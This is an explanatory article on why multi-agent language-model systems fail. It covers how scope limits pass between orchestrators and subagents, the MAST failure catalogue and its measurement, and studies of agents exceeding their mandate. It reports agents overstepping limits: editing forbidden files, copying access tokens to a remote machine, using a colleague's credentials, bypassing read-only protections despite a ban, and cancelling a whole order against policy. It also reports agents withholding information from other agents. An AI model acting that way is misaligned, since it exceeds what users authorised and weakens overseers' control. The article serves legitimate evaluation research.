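# Why multi-agent language-model systems fail, and what happens to limits on scope when work is delegated

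## How a multi-agent system works and how a limit passes through it

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task by exchanging messages or results. Each agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads some text, requests an action such as running a command, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer. Developers have used these systems for software engineering, drug discovery, scientific simulation and general-purpose assistance.

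Two early examples from 2023, ChatDev and MetaGPT, used language models to play the staff of a software company. In 2025 the idea moved into products. In June, Anthropic described the lead agent and parallel helpers behind its Research feature, and the account won over the programmer Simon Willison, who had been a sceptic. By August, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let users define their own helpers. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) reported that Claude Code gained teams of agents in February 2026. Later that year, OpenAI offered delegation both in its coding agent Codex and to developers who call its models directly.

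People who hand over a task usually attach limits to it, such as what to leave alone or how much to spend. An agent that does all the work itself has those limits in the same text as the work, but when several agents share the work, the limits have to be passed from one to the next.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test for invoice totals. The user tells the agent to change files only in the billing folder, add no new dependencies (outside software packages the project needs), use at most three helpers, and stop once the test passes.

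The agent that receives the request has a context, which is all the text available to the model at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's message, and the files and command outputs the agent has read so far. The model can't run a test by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request that the surrounding program carries out before adding the result to the context. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by much the same parts: a prompt that sets its initial state, a conversation that forms its current state, and tools through which it acts.

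Suppose the agent runs the test, and the error could come from rounding, a tax rate or a date. The agent splits the search among helpers, called subagents. It is then the orchestrator, the agent that divides the task, instructs the subagents and combines what they return. It starts each subagent with another tool call. In OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to call its models, this action is `spawn_agent`, and other actions let the orchestrator message, wait for or interrupt a subagent. The written instruction inside the `spawn_agent` call is the brief.

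A subagent usually receives very little besides its brief. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it starts without the user's conversation or the files the main agent has read. It gets its own system prompt, a snapshot of the repository's status and, in most cases, the project's standing instruction file. Two built-in research subagents don't receive that file either, so Anthropic tells users to restate any rule that must reach them, such as an instruction to ignore a particular folder. Even when the user chooses a subagent by name, the main agent writes the brief.

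So if the user typed "only the billing folder" into the chat and nowhere else, the rule normally reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator restates it. Some systems can pass on more context. In Claude Code, a fork is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, including the limits. OpenAI's `fork_turns` parameter lets the orchestrator set how much context to pass on.

Delegation passes on tools more easily than rules. A Claude Code subagent inherits the main conversation's tools unless someone restricts them. In OpenAI's Agents API, the coordinator and its subagents share one filesystem, and the subagents inherit the credentials for connected services. By default, then, a helper can edit files outside the billing folder, but it receives the user's rule against doing so only if the orchestrator repeats it. Restrictions in the system's settings are passed on more reliably. According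 to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex subagents inherit the current sandbox policy, the settings that limit what commands can access or change.

When a subagent finishes, it returns a report to the orchestrator. Passing work or results from one agent to another is called a handoff, so both the brief and the report are handoffs. The orchestrator reads the report but not the tool calls behind it. If the subagent reports "rounding error fixed, test passes" but omits its edit to a shared date library, the orchestrator has no sign of that edit until it inspects the changed files.

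The trace is the full record of the run, including every agent's messages, tool calls and results. The traces that Cemri and colleagues used to build their catalogue averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Traces can also be hard to get. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file and by default deletes it after 30 days. In the Responses API, the record shows that the orchestrator started a subagent, but the brief and the messages between agents are encrypted. The live event stream of the Agents API is not a full transcript, but developers can retrieve each subagent's saved history afterwards. Anyone who expects to investigate a broken limit should find out beforehand which records the system keeps in readable form.

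### Why people divide the work

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives three reasons to use subagents: to isolate context, to run tasks in parallel, and to apply specialised instructions.

The most obvious benefit of using several agents is parallel work. Three subagents can examine the rounding, the tax rate and the date at the same time, because none needs the others' results. Giving each agent a separate context also helps with a weakness of the models. OpenAI's introduction to the subject for Codex users describes "context pollution", in which logs and stack traces bury the useful information, and "context rot", in which performance degrades as less relevant detail fills the conversation. A subagent keeps that detail in its own context and returns a summary. The user's constraints are in the main conversation, so keeping it uncluttered helps the orchestrator keep track of them, but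 the same separation removes them from the context of the agent that does the editing.

Each specialised agent has its own duties and limits, which researchers call a role specification. For example, a reviewer may be allowed to read everything but edit nothing. The task specification, by contrast, is what the user asked for, including any constraints. Specialised roles can also make agents more independent. UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents* point out that a reviewer with a fresh context has no earlier choices of its own to defend.

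Delegation adds overhead because every subagent does its own model and tool work. For a quick fix, that overhead outweighs the benefit, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. By that advice, a single agent should handle the invoice test unless the cause of the failure is hard to find. Willison (2026) argues that the root agent doesn't need specialists to debug or review its output if it has tokens to spare (tokens are the units of text that models process), and that subagents are mainly useful for preserving the root agent's context. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

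### Common arrangements

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents pass work to which others, and which may end the run. Cemri and colleagues describe three topologies in the systems they studied.

MetaGPT works like an assembly line. Agents with different jobs, such as a coder and a verifier, follow written procedures modelled on those of a software company, and each passes its work to the next. A limit set at the start reaches the last agent only if every handoff preserves it.

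ChatDev is a hierarchy that divides software development into design, coding and testing, and divides each of those phases into subtasks. Two agents discuss each subtask, one setting the goal and the other assisting, until either writes an agreed marker that ends the conversation. HyperAgent is also a hierarchy, with a planner that sends work to agents for navigating, editing and running code. Its messages have a field for background and a field for the request, but no separate field for what to leave alone, so a limit has to be written into one of those two.

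The third arrangement has a central supervisor with workers around it. Cemri and colleagues built a system like this for AppWorld, a benchmark based on imitations of everyday apps. Its supervisor holds the user's details and passwords and talks separately to one agent per app. A limit passes through only one handoff here, but the supervisor has to repeat it to every worker it concerns. This arrangement isn't sharply distinct from a hierarchy, and HyperAgent's planner could also be called a supervisor.

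The orchestrator with subagents, as in Claude Code, is close to this third form, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends it as the starting point for most uses. The same guide covers an arrangement with no coordinator, in which agents read from and write to a shared store. No agent in this arrangement is responsible for passing on a limit. Two agents can also keep answering each other's entries indefinitely unless the designer sets a time budget or another stopping condition.

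### Four kinds of limit

The invoice request contains four limits on scope, and they differ in what it takes to obey them and to check them.

| Kind of limit | In the example | Agents it binds | Where a breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Change only the billing folder | Every agent that can edit files | The list of changed files |
| What | Add no new dependencies | Every agent that can edit or install | The project's dependency list, the code and the install commands |
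| How much | Use at most three helpers | The orchestrator, and any subagent that can start others | The calls in the trace that start agents |
| When to stop | Stop once the test passes | Every agent still at work | The steps in the trace after the first pass |

The first two are separate rules, though they can look like one because a project's dependency list often sits outside the folder in question. A subagent could copy a whole outside library into the billing folder, which would respect the "where" but break the "what". It could also install a package on the machine without changing any project file, and then only the commands in the trace would reveal it.

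The other two limits apply to how the run proceeds, so it is hard to tell from the final product whether they were followed. A correct two-line fix looks the same whether three helpers produced it or thirty. Stopping is also harder for a group than for one agent. If the subagent working on rounding gets the test to pass while the other two are still working, nothing stops them automatically. The orchestrator has to learn that the test passed and interrupt them, and until it does, they may keep changing code that no longer needs it.

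### Four points at which a limit can fail

If the run ends with the test passing and a file changed outside the billing folder, at least four sequences of events could have led to that result.

The user may never have stated the limit. If the user asked only to "fix the failing test", an edit to a shared library may be unwelcome, but no agent disobeyed an instruction. How much a system should infer is debatable. Cemri and colleagues hold that a well-designed system should be able to work from minimal user input if that input is clear.

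In the second history the user did state the limit, but the orchestrator left it out of the brief. The subagent received "find out why the invoice test fails and fix it", traced the fault to the shared date library and repaired it there. Judged against its brief, the subagent did good work. The UT Austin slides describe a brief as a contract with four fields (objective, output, tools and boundaries), and in this brief the boundaries field was empty. The slides also warn that a role name such as "researcher" does not set boundaries by itself.

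In the third case, the brief contained the rule and the subagent edited the library anyway. Only this case is plain disobedience by the subagent. MAST, the catalogue of failures by Cemri and colleagues, has separate entries for breaking the constraints of a task and breaking the constraints of a role. Nobody could tell this case from the second by looking only at the changed files. An investigator also needs to read the brief, so an encrypted brief is a real handicap.

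The fourth point is the check on the result. Failures at the other three points can cause the stray edit, while a missing check lets it reach the user, whatever its cause. A check also has to look for the right thing. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns that a verifier told only to decide whether the output is good will approve it without proper scrutiny. Even a strict check can be too narrow. Claude Code users can install a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and makes it continue if they fail. In the invoice example, that script would confirm that the test passes but miss the stray edit, a new dependency and a fourth helper.

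Unlike the user's other limits, the cap of three helpers applies to the orchestrator's own delegating, so the orchestrator can break it before any subagent starts work. The cap is also harder to pass on, because subagents in some systems can start subagents of their own. Claude Code allows this down to a depth of five levels and the Responses API sets no fixed limit on depth, while Codex by default lets only the main agent start others. An orchestrator can safely copy "change only the billing folder" into every brief, but if it copies "use at most three helpers", it can start three subagents that each start three more. Twelve subagents are then at work, although every agent kept to the number it was given. To pass on a numerical limit, an orchestrator therefore has to divide up the number or forbid further delegation.

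The instruction "at most three helpers" is also ambiguous, because it could limit how many run at once or how many run in total. OpenAI's subagent setting in the Responses API, three by default, limits only how many are active at once across the whole tree. Under that setting, an orchestrator can start a fourth helper as soon as one of the first three finishes, which the user may not have meant to allow.

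## Building a catalogue of failures from traces

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 failure modes, or ways in which a run can go wrong. Several 2026 papers use it to label their own runs or compare their own catalogues with it, so anyone who investigates a broken limit is likely to meet its terms. The percentages attached to the modes need more care than the names, because the percentages depend on how Cemri and colleagues drew up the list and on the language model that did most of the labelling.

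### From traces to a list

Cemri and colleagues began with about 150 traces from five open-source systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, the agents for AppWorld, and AG2. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and they ran it on school mathematics problems. They chose tasks that each system was meant to handle, taking them from the benchmark its makers had reported results on, if there was one.

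Six expert annotators started reading the traces without a list of failures. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology that builds categories from the material instead of testing ones chosen beforehand. An annotator reads a trace, gives a short label to each passage where something goes wrong, and compares every new label with the existing ones. The reading stops when further traces no longer produce new kinds of label. The team then groups related labels into failure modes, and the modes into categories.

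One AppWorld trace shows how much judgement it takes to classify failures. A supervisor told the agent for the phone app to log in with an email address. The phone agent read the app's documentation, which asks for a phone number, but used the email address anyway and reported only that the credentials were wrong. The supervisor never asked what the app expected, and after a few more exchanges it marked the task as failed. Under MAST, this counts as two failures, because the phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. Another team could reasonably have recorded a single failure called "wrong login".

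Cemri and colleagues excluded from the catalogue common faults of language models, such as repeating the same text, because a single model can show them on its own. This rule is hard to apply consistently. For example, the catalogue includes disobeying a task's constraints, which a single agent can also do.

### Measuring agreement between people

A list like this is only useful if different readers apply it in the same way. Three of the experts tested that in three rounds. In each round they separately labelled five traces, deciding for every mode whether the trace showed it, and then computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two people agree beyond what luck would produce:

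kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both people kept their own rates of "yes" and "no" but assigned the answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Two annotators who each mark a random tenth of the boxes will agree on 82% of them on average, mainly boxes that both left empty. If two annotators with the same marking rates agree on 90% of the boxes, kappa is only 0.44.

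Agreement in the first round was very weak, with a kappa of 0.24. The experts split, merged, added, removed and redefined failure modes until they agreed about all five traces. They then tested the revised list on five new traces, since they had used the first five to revise it, and kappa rose to 0.92. On another five, it was 0.84.

Cemri and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.88 in their abstract. They say it covers all 15 traces, but it is exactly the mean of the scores from the second and third rounds, so it probably covers only ten. The score also measures agreement among three people who had just rewritten the definitions together. A newcomer who has only the written definitions might agree with them less.

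The human labels that the team later released cover 19 traces in four rounds, which used lists of 18, 17, 17 and finally 14 modes. If the first three are the rounds described above, the experts reached 0.88 with a 17-mode draft rather than the final list of 14.

A single kappa for a whole list can also hide poor agreement on one entry. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of how to debug multi-agent systems, had three people independently label 536 failure cases. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (which works for more than two raters), was 0.811 on the type of node at which a run failed but 0.374 on whether a run showed repeated or stalled progress. The study's categories differ from MAST's, but MAST has a similar entry, step repetition, which is the most common failure mode in the final version.

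### Handing the labelling to a model

Reading 15,000 lines per trace is slow, so Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model do most of it. They gave o1 the definitions of the failure modes and asked it which ones a trace showed, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. With the definitions alone, its kappa against the human experts was 0.58. When they added examples of each mode to the prompt, kappa rose to 0.77, precision to 0.833 and recall to 0.77.

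Precision is the share of the judge's labels that the experts agreed with. The judge's precision was 0.833, so about one in six of its labels was wrong by the experts' standard. Recall is the share of the experts' labels that the judge also found. The judge's recall was 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the experts' labels.

These scores come from a very small test. The introduction to the first version mentions ten traces, while the methods section describes the five traces of the third round. Five traces and 17 modes would make 85 yes-or-no decisions. If the experts marked 13 failures and o1 marked 12, 10 of which matched, then precision would be 10/12 and recall 10/13. The two sides would agree on 80 of the 85 decisions, or 94%, which is the accuracy that Cemri and colleagues report. Chance agreement would be 75%, giving a kappa of 0.77. These counts are inferred from the published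 scores. Ten traces with every count doubled would fit equally well, but 14 modes with the same hits and misses would give an accuracy of 93%.

On those counts, a judge that answered "no" every time would have been 85% accurate, so the accuracy of 94% is much less informative than it looks. The precision is also uncertain, since 10 correct labels out of 12 are compatible with a true precision from about 55% to 95%.

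A single label is also less reliable when the failure mode is rare. Suppose the judge errs at the same rate on every mode, and one mode occurs in 10 of 1,000 runs. The judge would find about 8 of the 10, but it would also raise nearly 30 false alarms among the other 990 runs, so most of its labels for that mode would be wrong. Averages over many traces can still be accurate if false alarms and misses roughly balance. But anyone making a decision about one run should open the trace and find the passage that supports the label.

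When a judge and one human disagree often, the judge may be at fault or the categories may be vague. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, a November 2026 paper on catalogues of reasoning failures, points out that it takes a second human to tell which. In that paper, two people who never saw each other's labels reached a kappa of 0.659 on an interpretive judgement. MAST had several human readers, who agreed with one another better (0.88) than o1 agreed with them (0.77), so the gap is probably due mostly to the judge.

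A kappa of 0.77 is ordinary for this kind of work. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a later catalogue drawn from published papers and GitHub, reports agreement between a human and a model of 0.72 on the papers and 0.81 on the GitHub material. It checked agreement between humans separately, on a sample that included 150 failure episodes, which is a far larger human check than MAST had.

Once the judge was in place, the collection grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The two added frameworks, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are both general-purpose assistants. A model therefore assigned almost all the labels behind the final version's percentages.

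### The 14 modes and their shares

The table gives each mode's share in the first version (March 2025) and the final version (October 2025). The definitions are shortened from those of Cemri and colleagues.

| Mode | What goes wrong | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **37.17%** | **44.2%** |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent or the system breaks a constraint or requirement of the task | 15.2% | 11.8% |
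| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent oversteps or neglects its assigned role, for example by acting as another agent | 1.57% | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps they have already completed | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and an agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.36% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop | 6.54% | 12.4% |
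| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **31.41%** | **32.3%** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and loses its progress | 5.50% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 2.09% | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective | 5.50% | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and doesn't pass it on | 6.02% | 0.85% |
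| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 4.71% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't follow from its own stated reasoning | 7.59% | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **31.41%** | **23.5%** |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective | 8.64% | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check covers only part of it | 9.16% | 8.2% |
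| 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but fails to validate the result properly | 13.61% | 9.1% |

Each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so each percentage is a share of all the failures that the team and its judge labelled, not the chance that a run will show that failure.

A mode's share of labels can differ widely from the share of runs in which it occurs. Suppose one run shows five different modes, none of them 1.1, and another shows only 1.1. Mode 1.1 then makes up one label in six, or 17%, but occurs in half of the runs. In the final version, Cemri and colleagues also give counts per run for systems built on openly available models. In four sets of 100 runs, the judge found mode 1.1 in 35, 12, 76 and 94. Those counts can't be worked out from the mode's 11.8% share of labels. Some of the runs with the label also succeeded at their task, so a label doesn't prove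 that the run failed or that this mode was the reason.

Failure modes also tend to occur together. In the first version, the correlations between the three categories ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, and Cemri and colleagues suggest that one failure may cause others. In the phone-app trace, for example, the supervisor would have had nothing to clarify if the phone agent had passed on what it read. The shares count each consequence as a separate failure, so they can't show how many failures fixing one mode would prevent.

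*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, deals with this by giving each failed run any number of MAST labels but only one primary label. Its check on the primary labels found exact agreement in 87.5% of cases. This isn't necessarily worse than the original judge's 94% accuracy, because choosing the same mode out of 14 is harder than agreeing that most modes are absent. Even so, the paper doesn't treat its labels as evidence that a particular consultation caused a failure.

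MAST covers some of the limits in the invoice example better than others. An agent that carries on after the test passes falls under 1.5, and one that stops too early falls under 3.1. A fourth helper has no entry of its own, though it would count under 1.1 if the user had set the cap. MAST also has no mode for an orchestrator that leaves a limit out of a brief. The closest is information withholding (2.4), since the orchestrator knows something that the subagent needs. But a low share for 2.4 doesn't show that briefs usually include the limits, because the annotators weren't comparing each brief with the user's request.

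### How the list changed between versions

*Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, a workshop version of the study, lists 18 modes in four categories, based on four annotators' work on the same number of systems as the March version. One of its categories, "organizational breakdowns", no longer exists as such. The March version contains a diagram of an intermediate draft with 15 modes, in which 1.1 is called "task constraint violation" and there is a mode for disruptive backtracking that has since disappeared. Researchers using grounded theory expect the list to change as they read, and the first round of labelling had shown that this one needed to. Still, 14 is the number one team settled on, and a different team could have settled on another.

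The share of labelled failures attributed to disobeying the task specification also fell, from 15.2% in March 2025 to 10.98% in the second version and 11.8% in the final one. That moved it from the most common failure mode to the fourth, behind step repetition, reasoning-action mismatch and unawareness of termination conditions. Information withholding fell from 6.02% to 0.85%. Someone who used the March figures to decide where delegation goes wrong would have put far more weight on agents withholding information than the later figures support.

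At least part of the movement could come from the choice of traces. Cemri and colleagues found relatively few coordination failures between agents in AG2 and relatively few verification failures in ChatDev, so the pooled share of each type of failure depends on how many traces each system contributes. If a team added several hundred more AG2 runs, the share of coordination failures would probably drop even though no system had changed.

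The name of the first category also changed, which may have affected readers more than it affected the data. In March it was "specification and system design failures". The second version shortened this to "specification issues", and the final abstract by Cemri and colleagues has "system design issues". The category includes agents that repeat steps, lose their history or miss the signal to stop, and any of these can happen under a clear instruction. Even mode 1.1 includes cases in which the user stated the constraint plainly and the system broke it. The name "specification issues" could easily lead a reader to conclude, mistakenly, that badly written instructions cause over 40% of failures.

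*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026) still gives the second version's category shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, along with the old name, eight months after the final version appeared. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on handoffs, matches its checks to MAST modes but omits the modes' frequencies because they differ between revisions. That is the better choice for most purposes, but anyone who needs a percentage should also give the version it comes from.

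### Which systems the numbers describe

All seven frameworks are open source, and several began as research projects. The final collection uses GPT-4-generation models from OpenAI, Claude 3 models, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, so it mostly reflects the models of 2024 and early 2025. It covers no commercial products such as Claude Code or Codex. Cemri and colleagues don't claim their list covers every failure.

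Cemri and colleagues also report how often each system failed at its task. In the final version, the rates range from 41% to 86.7%. These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems were tested on different tasks. The agents with the 86.7% rate were operating simulated apps in AppWorld, while HyperAgent was fixing bugs in real software and AG2 was solving mathematics problems. In the March version, AG2 failed on only 15.2% of its problems, which were easier school exercises. (The March share for mode 1.1 is also 15.2%, by coincidence.) The final version uses harder mathematics problems, and the lowest failure rate rose to 41%.

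ChatDev and MetaGPT can be compared more fairly because both wrote small programs from a set called ProgramDev. In March, ChatDev failed on 75% of them and MetaGPT on 34%. But MetaGPT's rate later changed to 60%, so even this gap is too unstable to support a general claim that assembly lines work better than hierarchies.

A catalogue built from other systems differs from MAST. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private documents and an isolated workspace, and the agents ran in current coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex. The researchers identified 20 failure modes, including scope distortion, which has no exact counterpart in MAST. Scope distortion occurs when an agent hands over part of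 a task and drops, narrows or broadens a directive, such as a price ceiling or an approval requirement.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed failures of this kind because they assumed a single orchestrator, a shared workspace or a single client. This explains the failure modes involving deception and leaks between rival parties better than it explains scope distortion, since an orchestrator that serves one user can also drop a price ceiling when it writes a brief. Shekkizhar and colleagues also checked their labels differently, comparing the important ones with logs of what had happened on each agent's machine. This let them test an agent's claim that it had no access to a file, which an annotator with only the messages between agents would have to trust.

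## Judging whether a specification was disobeyed

MAST's failure mode 1.1, disobeying the task specification, covers both constraints and requirements, so an agent that leaves out a required feature gets the same label as one that edits a forbidden folder. Checking whether agents obey limits on scope therefore requires going back to the traces to separate the two cases.

### A procedure for a single run

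A reviewer first lists the constraints, one per line. For the invoice request, these are the four limits and the requirement to fix the test. The reviewer then notes beside each constraint where it came from and which agents had it in their context, because a subagent can't disobey a rule it never received.

Judging whether an agent disobeyed a constraint also requires checking whether anyone stated it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks and looked for unauthorised actions, such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of credentials. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the scenarios when the prompt spelled out the authorised scope, and in 17.1% when they removed that statement. Their significance test fits 13 oversteps in 76 scenarios, a count inferred from the published figures. In those 17.1% of scenarios, the agent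 went beyond what the user had authorised but didn't break a stated limit.

The investigator next looks for the action that bears on each constraint. One edit outside the billing folder is enough to show that an agent broke a prohibition. Showing that an agent skipped a requirement, such as running the test, takes much longer, because the investigator has to read the whole trace, including every subagent's transcript, to confirm that no agent ran it.

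The reviewer then decides whether the action breached the constraint, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool of the same name that has this option. One of its checks is whether a customer confirmed a change before the agent made it. A model marks each criterion as clearly met, clearly broken or unclear, and discards the unclear ones. This protects agents from false accusations, but a real breach can be missed if the logs are incomplete.

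The last step is to decide whether the agent did too little or too much. Given a list of expected actions, any that are missing from the trace count as too little, and any actions in the trace that aren't on the list count as too much. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied this method to τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. An AI judge had flagged 171 harmful or disallowed actions, and the comparison with the list confirmed an extra action in 155 of those cases.

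But an extra action isn't necessarily a breach. Cao and colleagues found that the list for some τ-bench tasks omits legitimate ways of doing the job. In the invoice example, a subagent might read the date library while looking for the fault. The user never mentioned doing this, but it doesn't break the user's rule, which was only about changing files.

### MAST's own examples

Cemri and colleagues illustrate mode 1.1 with a Wordle game. They asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and its program used a fixed list of words. That is hardly a breach, since a fixed list can supply a different word every day. They then asked for a game "without having a fixed word bank", with a new word chosen at random each day. ChatDev again used a fixed list, which clearly breached the specification, and it also introduced new errors.

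It is less obvious whether this failure was an addition or an omission, but it is better described as a missing feature. The program gave the user no way to get words from somewhere other than a list, and nothing outside the program was touched. The list looks like something extra because the user phrased the constraint as a prohibition.

MetaGPT's chess program is a simpler case of doing too little. The code works out legal moves for pawns and has a comment where the logic for the other pieces should be. The tests check that a knight, bishop, rook, queen and king can each make one legal move, but none of them checks that the program refuses an illegal one. Cemri and colleagues label the trace with both 1.1 and incorrect verification (3.3).

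The paper's example of incomplete verification (3.2) is another faulty chess program, written by ChatDev. It compiled but had bugs when it ran, because ChatDev had not checked it against the rules of chess. A chess program that breaks those rules also fails a requirement of the task, so disobeying the task specification (1.1) would have fitted too. Read literally, the definition of 1.1 covers nearly every wrong answer, so annotators have to decide which errors count as disobedience.

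The standard example of disobeying the role specification (1.2) is a ChatDev agent in the role of chief product officer, which ended discussions with the chief executive before they had fully addressed the task's constraints. It is hard to identify a rule that the officer broke, because ChatDev lets either agent end a conversation. The original prompt for the chief executive describes an active decision-maker but doesn't give it the sole right to end a conversation. Cemri and colleagues added that right when they revised the prompts. The product officer's prompt isn't among the originals they print, so it may have contained a rule against ending conversations. On the published evidence, though, the officer used a power that the system gave it, and the fault was a missing limit in the role specification.

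HyperAgent's Navigator is supposed to find relevant code for the Planner. While working on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, it also worked out a possible fix, but it sent the Planner only the code snippets. Cemri and colleagues label this as disobeying the role specification and withholding information (2.4). Devising a fix went beyond the role, but the harm came from withholding it, since the Navigator changed no files and the fix could have helped the Planner.

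In another trace, about the code checker pylint, the Navigator again worked out a fix but reported only where the relevant code was. This time the label is reasoning-action mismatch (2.6), with no mention of the role. Mode 1.2 accounts for only 1.5% of the labels, so a few choices like this could change its share noticeably.

None of these cases involves an agent crossing a boundary to reach something protected. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a case that does, which OpenAI reported with its GPT-5.6 Sol model. A user had asked the model only to keep a job alive. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. The 11.8% share for mode 1.1 is not an estimate of how often agents cross such boundaries. Many of MAST's traces come from writing small programs or solving mathematics problems,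 where there is little protected material for an agent to reach.

Lim and Neo built tests that give the agent an opportunity to disobey. They cut off real coding sessions partway through and had another model continue them by playing the user and supplying the tool results. In one scenario, the agent's own credentials fail and a colleague's valid ones are in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent needs to edit is read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, so any change to the project is unrequested.

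A judge scored each run from 1 to 10 on overeagerness, meaning how far the agent's actions went past the user's mandate, and on how serious their consequences were. Separate scores make sense because an agent can go far beyond a request without doing much damage. Average overeagerness was low, at 1.38 to 1.53 for the three models, and about seven in ten runs scored 1. Agents used the colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of runs.

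The researchers then added an explicit ban on bypassing file protections to the project's instruction file. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in some runs. Those runs are the clearest case of a model disobeying a limit in the evidence so far, although they involve a single agent with no delegation.

### Other modes that bear on scope

A run can also break a limit without getting either "disobey" label. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten failure categories for its diagnostic tool, AgentScope, and puts stopping and looping in a different group from failing to follow instructions. The table maps four MAST modes to a direction, a limit and the nearest AgentScope category.

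| MAST mode | Share of labels | Direction | What it can break | AgentScope category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | Too much | A cap on time or spending | Step loop |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Too much | A rule about when to stop | Termination miss |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | Often both | The choice of what to work on | No direct match |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | Too little | The requirement to finish | Premature termination |

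An AG2 trace illustrates the stopping problem. One agent correctly says that a question about gift ribbon can't be answered because the numbers are missing. The other tells it to continue, and repeats the same message after each further explanation. The identical wording suggests that the reply is scripted. If so, neither agent misjudged when to stop, and the program that runs the conversation needs fixing.

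Derailment is harder to classify as doing too much or too little. In another AG2 trace, the question is how much John spent at a market. The agents find the right answer, $4,500, but then calculate how much money he has left and give $5,500 as the final answer. They did an extra calculation and failed to give the answer the user wanted, but they did not break any limit set by the user.

Step repetition breaks a limit only if there is one on time or cost. In one HyperAgent trace, the Planner writes out the same plan twice, which is wasteful but permitted. The shares of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.3 add up to 47.3%, but this total therefore can't be used as the share of failures that involve exceeding the scope of a task.

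### A category that includes doing too much

AgentRx has a category that expressly covers both directions. Barke and colleagues define "instruction/plan adherence failure" to include under-execution, where an agent misses required steps, and over-execution, where it takes unplanned or unnecessary actions. A three-part checklist decides whether a step belongs there:

- Was the agent pursuing the user's actual goal?
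- Did it already have all the information it needed?
- Did it skip, reorder or add an action, contrary to what the policy or the correct solution required?

The first two questions exclude agents that misunderstood the request or lacked a fact. This makes the category narrower than MAST's 1.1, which can apply whatever the reason for the breach.

The researchers annotated 170 failed runs. They took 39 from τ-bench's shop tasks, 42 from Flash (a Microsoft system for handling cloud-service incidents) and 44 from Magentic-One. The other 45 came from MAST and from Who&When, a collection of failures labelled by agent and step. For each run, annotators marked every failure and then identified the critical one, the earliest failure from which the run never recovered. Only the critical failure determines which of nine categories the run falls into. Three people independently annotated 30 of the runs,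 with an average kappa of 0.89 between pairs.

Adherence failures were critical in 20.5% of the τ-bench runs, 23.8% of the Flash runs, 18.2% of the Magentic-One runs and 33.3% of the mixed set. These percentages are consistent with a total of 41 out of 170 runs, or 24%. That figure is a share of failed runs, while MAST reports shares of labels, so the two can't be compared directly.

Barke and colleagues don't report how many of these failures involved doing less than instructed and how many involved doing more. The examples they print mostly show agents doing less. A web-browsing agent didn't download and search a PDF as instructed, and a Flash agent left out the instruction to delete a virtual machine.

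The clearest example of an agent doing too much is outside the adherence category. A τ-bench customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, and the agent cancelled the entire order. It had wrongly assumed that it could cancel part of an order, which the shop's policy doesn't allow. Barke and colleagues attribute this to a bad plan and label it "intent–plan misalignment". That explanation is reasonable, but the agent had the policy and acted against it, so the adherence checklist arguably fits too. Someone who searched only the adherence category for overreach would miss this case.

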